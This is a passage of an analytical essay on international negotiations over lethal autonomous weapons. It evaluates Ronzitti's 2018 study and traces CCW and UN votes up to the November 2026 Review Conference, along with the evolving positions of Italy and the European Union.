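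Ronzitti considers only an ad hoc conference as the alternative, but states can also use the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia never signed the treaty, but China joined it in 2020, so moving to the Assembly does not necessarily keep out every large power.

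### Votes in New York, vetoes in Geneva

The Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its first resolution, which passed by 152 votes to 4 with American support, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York for 2025. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and China abstained.

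Both sides of the argument can cite these votes. They show that a large majority wants negotiations and has only been waiting for agreement in the CCW. They also suggest that Ronzitti was right about who would stay away, since a government that votes against a non-binding resolution is unlikely to ratify a treaty with the same aim.

The majority has had much less success in Geneva. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many states asked for a mandate to negotiate. The conference instead gave the governmental experts ten more days of meetings to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

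Pressure grew before the next conference. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the governmental experts that their draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries that agreed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Belgium's support is notable because it had proposed a very narrow definition in 2017. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, suggested a slower timetable with a draft protocol by 2028.

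The United States proposed a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the Review Conference of 2031. In its paper of 4 November, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, it argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The declaration that France and Germany suggested in 2017 was similar in form, but they wanted it because they thought it too early for law, whereas the United States now doubts that law is needed.

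The American argument about speed is a good one, but states can stay out of a declaration, just as Ronzitti worried they would stay out of a treaty. More than fifty states endorsed the political declaration on the military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023, but Russia and China did not.

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and overran into the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but news agencies confirm the main facts. Schialer's proposal for a protocol had majority support at the start of the week. By Thursday evening delegations had bracketed its main terms as disputed and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".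 On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, but hardly anyone knew what that meant in a convention that is already a framework.

The supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages, accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and later dropping that presumption. At about two in the morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the text contained neither.

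Under the final mandate, the governmental experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. They will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Their tasks include examining whether humanitarian law needs codifying and developing, and recommending the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Both choices that Ronzitti described in 2018 therefore remain open.

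Russia's role in this is fairly clear. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the failure to open formal negotiations to Russia, while Thöni said only that "some countries" had objected to the word. The United States opposed a binding outcome. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) relays a Swiss news report that names it among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

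Officials and campaigners disagreed about how significant the result was. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The result is some progress, since the experts must now draft the instrument itself and not only its elements. But the elements took three years, and any one government can still block the experts from recommending a protocol.

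Løvold thinks states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Ronzitti's objection to this is still persuasive, particularly for countries with dangerous neighbours. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrain Japan without limiting the weapons around it. But the CCW doesn't solve this problem, because a state can let a protocol pass and then decline to join it. Ronzitti compared a widely accepted CCW protocol with a partial treaty outside the CCW, but if the talks fail again in 2028, the choice will be between a partial treaty and no treaty.

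A partial treaty would probably influence states outside it less than the cluster munitions treaty has. Investigators can photograph unexploded bomblets and identify the weapon that dropped them, but they can rarely tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or the software chose the target. A government that is unlikely to be caught has less to fear from public disapproval.

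## What did he say about Italy and the European Union?

Ronzitti thought that Italy had been too passive in the Geneva talks and that the European Union had practically no position on autonomous weapons. Both criticisms were largely fair in March 2018. Italy has since supported a CCW protocol that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. EU governments' positions have also moved closer together, but in September 2025 only about half of them signed a joint statement calling the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

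### Italy's part in the talks before 2018

Ronzitti wrote that Italy had given regulation only generic support. Italian experts attended the three informal meetings, but no Italian took part as a governmental expert in 2017 or sat on the panels around which that session was built. Italy submitted no working paper, although Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Germany did. It also missed two expert conferences in 2016, one at the US Naval War College and one at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London.

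The missing paper seems the most serious of these failings, because any delegation can write one, and other delegations then have to deal with what it proposes. Absence from a conference in London does a government little harm, and a government may not be able to choose who sits on a panel.

At the informal meeting of 2016, Italy said that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but it supported regulation based on meaningful human control, which means that people must keep real influence over the choice and attack of targets. It considered a complete ban premature because the context was still unclear. In 2017 it aligned itself with the EU's general statement and added that its ministries were still consulting each other and the industries concerned. It was particularly interested in the overlap between civilian and military uses, and called the CCW the natural place to discuss the subject.

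Italian campaigners described the government's position more critically. Archivio Disarmo's *Killer robots* (2018), a programme for a seminar that the Rome peace research institute helped organise, says Italy opposed regulation as well as a ban. It quotes the government as calling a total ban "or other types of general limits" premature. According to the programme, Italy also thought existing humanitarian law was enough for judging the weapons case by case.

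The organisers wanted a ban and had a reason to make the government look reluctant, but the quoted words are hard to dismiss. Perhaps Italy supported human control in principle but saw no need yet for new rules to enforce it. If so, Ronzitti made Italy's position sound firmer than it was.

### A national doctrine and a disputed vote

Ronzitti wanted Italy to take a more active part in the talks, and he thought an Italian doctrine on autonomous weapons was "of vital importance" because of the country's research in artificial intelligence and robotics. Experts from the relevant ministries, including Defence, would help draft it. He did not say what it should contain. The proposal still makes sense as a way to end Italy's silence in Geneva, since its diplomats can hardly submit a paper on human control while their ministries are still deciding their position.

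He also wanted a role for industry, especially companies developing artificial intelligence, so that the debate on weapons would not hinder civilian robotics. Such companies can tell officials which rules would restrict harmless products. Some may also hope to sell to the armed forces, a conflict of interest he does not discuss.

Some Italian researchers in these fields did not share this fear of a ban. Before the government experts met in March 2019, a lawyer, two scientists and a campaigner from the Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, an Italian disarmament network, launched the *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica e discipline collegate*, an appeal for researchers to sign. It praises what artificial intelligence could do for transport, industry and health care, and asks the government and Parliament to support a binding treaty against fully autonomous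 weapons. Its authors evidently thought that a treaty could separate the weapons from the rest of their work.

Ronzitti suggests that Parliament could get the government's attention by returning to a motion from the previous legislature. He writes that the Chamber of Deputies approved the motion, by Maria Chiara Carrozza and other deputies, on 6 December 2017. As he describes it, the motion called for an international moratorium on developing autonomous weapons and a ban on developing and selling them within Italy.

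Archivio Disarmo gives a different account of the vote. According to its programme, the Chamber debated and rejected a motion by another deputy, Stefano Quintarelli, that proposed a ban. The deputies instead approved some rather generic texts that pointed roughly in the direction the campaigners wanted.

Both accounts could be true if the Carrozza motion was one of the generic texts. Italian governments often accept a motion only after its sponsors soften the wording, and Ronzitti may have described what the deputies first requested. But a national ban on development and sale is not generic, so his summary probably overstates what the Chamber adopted. In any case, a motion is a political instruction to the government, not a law. This one had not produced an Italian ban on these weapons, and seven months later the campaigners still described the government as opposed to one.

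Like Ronzitti, the seminar's organisers wanted to bring the subject back to Parliament. They held the event in a parliamentary building in July 2018, with deputies from several parties on the programme.

### Why he called the EU's stance a "non-position"

Ronzitti calls the EU's position generic and "practically a non-position". He exempts the European Parliament from this criticism. In February 2014, before the first informal meeting in Geneva, the Parliament adopted a resolution on drones that also asked the EU's foreign policy chief, the member states and the Council, where their governments sit, to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

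The Council was more cautious. After the informal meetings, and again in mid-November 2016, it welcomed the experts' work and supported their recommendation to set up a governmental group. It added that humanitarian law and other relevant international law must govern autonomous weapons. Ronzitti says the Council took a procedural position and avoided the substance.

He then says that the Council favoured regulation over an absolute ban, which is difficult to reconcile with having no position. "No position" is the better description, because the Council had not asked for any new rule. However, the EU did have a clear view on the main decision on autonomous weapons before the Review Conference of December 2016, which was whether to create the governmental group.

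The EU could not agree on a common position on a ban. Its foreign policy generally requires unanimity, and its members disagreed about almost everything else in the talks. Belgium wanted a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons, the Netherlands opposed a moratorium, and France and Germany preferred a political declaration. Britain, then still a member, opposed any treaty. Austria joined the countries calling for a ban in April 2018, a month after Ronzitti's study.

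Governments agreed much more on human control, which Italy, the Netherlands, France, Germany and Britain all supported in some form. The EU could probably have agreed on a sentence requiring human control, even if each government understood it differently, and such a sentence would have been more useful than a reminder that existing law applied.

Ronzitti's charge fairly describes what the EU said, but it is less fair as a criticism of the EU's institutions, which could not adopt a position that its member governments would not accept. The European Parliament could call for a ban more easily because its foreign policy resolutions are not binding.

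### Italy since 2018

Italy's position became much more definite after the governmental experts received their 2023 mandate to work on the elements of an instrument. In *Ambassador Leonardo Bencini's statement at the Meeting*, the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament says that Italy supports a "two-tier approach", which would ban systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. Before that, Italy had mostly supported the process. In October 2022, for example, it backed the group's mandate in a UN statement and said that the CCW's structure and scope had to adapt to new military technology.

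Bencini also told the group that Italy wants the instrument to become an additional protocol to the CCW, with sufficient human control and clear accountability, according to the Permanent Mission's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. This answers both questions that Ronzitti left open in his conclusion, since a protocol is binding and the two tiers combine prohibition with regulation. Italy's position has changed considerably since its government called general limits premature.

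In September 2025 Italy joined a statement that Brazil read to the governmental experts on behalf of 39 CCW parties and three observer states. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) also lists France and Germany, which had thought a legal text premature eight years earlier.

By 2026 Italy was commenting on the draft section by section. In March the Permanent Mission defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can "identify, select, and engage targets without further human intervention". Under this definition, the system must be autonomous in all three phases. Italy acknowledged that states still disagreed, but thought the wording then under discussion brought them closer to consensus.

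Under this definition, Italy's 2016 claim that no such weapons existed looks doubtful. The Dardo, the Italian navy's close-in anti-missile gun, seems to meet all three conditions. Italy can accept this classification more easily under a two-tier approach than under a general ban, because a defensive gun could stay legal with limits on its use.

Italy was also flexible about wording. In the section on legal reviews of new weapons, its Permanent Mission accepted removing a reference to "human judgment and control appropriate to the context". It reasoned that another section already covered human control and that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I would still apply to new weapons and significant modifications. This reasoning is legally sound for Italy, which is bound by the article, but it is less reassuring about states outside the protocol or the parties that Ronzitti said carried out no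 reviews.

The Permanent Mission's *Italy's participation in the opening of the first 2026 session* (2026) describes Italy as an active participant in the debate since 2013. Ronzitti would hardly have called Italy's role in 2017 "active", but the word is reasonable for the later years.

Italy was more restrained just before the Review Conference. In a statement of 7 September 2026, the Permanent Mission again called the CCW the "natural forum" for autonomous weapons, praised the consensus on the elements and looked forward to agreeing on "further steps", but it did not repeat the call for a protocol. Although Italy supports a protocol, it was not among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations for 2027. In November, like every other party, it accepted a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be binding.

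Italy's commitment to the CCW matches Ronzitti's advice against negotiating elsewhere, but Italy already held this position before he wrote. Italy has largely become the more active participant he asked for. Nothing suggests that his study caused this change, and Italy moved in the same direction as France and Germany.

His national doctrine has made less progress, although the Italian foreign ministry helped pay for a long report by Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues (2025), *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione*, which Archivio Disarmo prepared with an association of Italian scientists for disarmament. The report treats meaningful human control as a condition for respecting humanitarian law, and warns that supervision can become a formality when an operator under great pressure simply goes along with the machine. This risk extends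 to software that only recommends targets, which the Geneva definition of autonomous weapons does not obviously cover.

But the report is not a doctrine in Ronzitti's sense. Independent researchers wrote it, and according to a notice at the front, the opinions are theirs and not necessarily the ministry's. No public Italian doctrine drawn up by the ministries together with industry is known. Bencini's statements in Geneva contain parts of one: a definition, a division between banned and permitted weapons, and a preferred legal form. They do not cover how Italian officers should control such weapons.

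A government that wanted to go further would probably have public support. In an online survey of 802 Italians for the same project, 74 per cent opposed the military use of autonomous weapons, up from 69 per cent in 2019, and 15 per cent favoured it (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025, *Intelligenza artificiale vs intelligenza popolare*). Asked about decisions to attack, 65 per cent wanted human control in every case and another 21 per cent thought the weapons should not exist. Since 85 per cent said they knew little or nothing about the subject, these answers may reflect a general dislike of the idea more than a view on any particular treaty.

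### The European Union since 2018

In September 2018 the European Parliament again called for an international ban, by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions. According to the announcement reproduced by Spataro (2018), it also asked the member states, the Council and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, to agree on a common position that ensured meaningful human control and to "speak with one voice" in international talks. The request supports Ronzitti's complaint, because the Parliament would not have needed to ask for a common position if the EU already had a satisfactory one. The Parliament called for a ban again in January 2021.

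The EU adopted one binding rule of its own that year. The regulation that created the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that could attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control. Ronzitti could no longer have called the EU's stance a non-position. The rule covers only the fund's money, so a member state can still develop such a weapon from its national budget.

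In February 2026, fourteen members of the European Parliament, six of them from Italy, asked the EU's foreign policy chief what position the EU delegation had taken in the UN meetings and what instructions it had received. In the same question, *Sistemi di armi letali autonomi controllati dall'IA. Non perdiamo la nostra umanità* (Tamburrano, Della Valle and colleagues, 2026), they asked whether the Commission would propose that member states give up these weapons or at least regulate them strictly, though they conceded that national security is a matter for the member states. Members often use parliamentary questions to apply pressure, so this one does not prove that the delegation had no position.

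By then the governments agreed on more than they had in 2017. Fourteen of the EU's twenty-seven members, including Italy, signed the joint statement of September 2025. The Netherlands did not, but a Dutch ambassador was chairing the talks. Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, all near Russia, did not sign either, although Finland did. The EU still made joint statements, and Italy aligned itself with one at the preparatory meeting in September 2026 before adding its own remarks.

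EU members also differed over how fast to move. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among seven countries that proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The other twenty-four EU members did not join the proposal.
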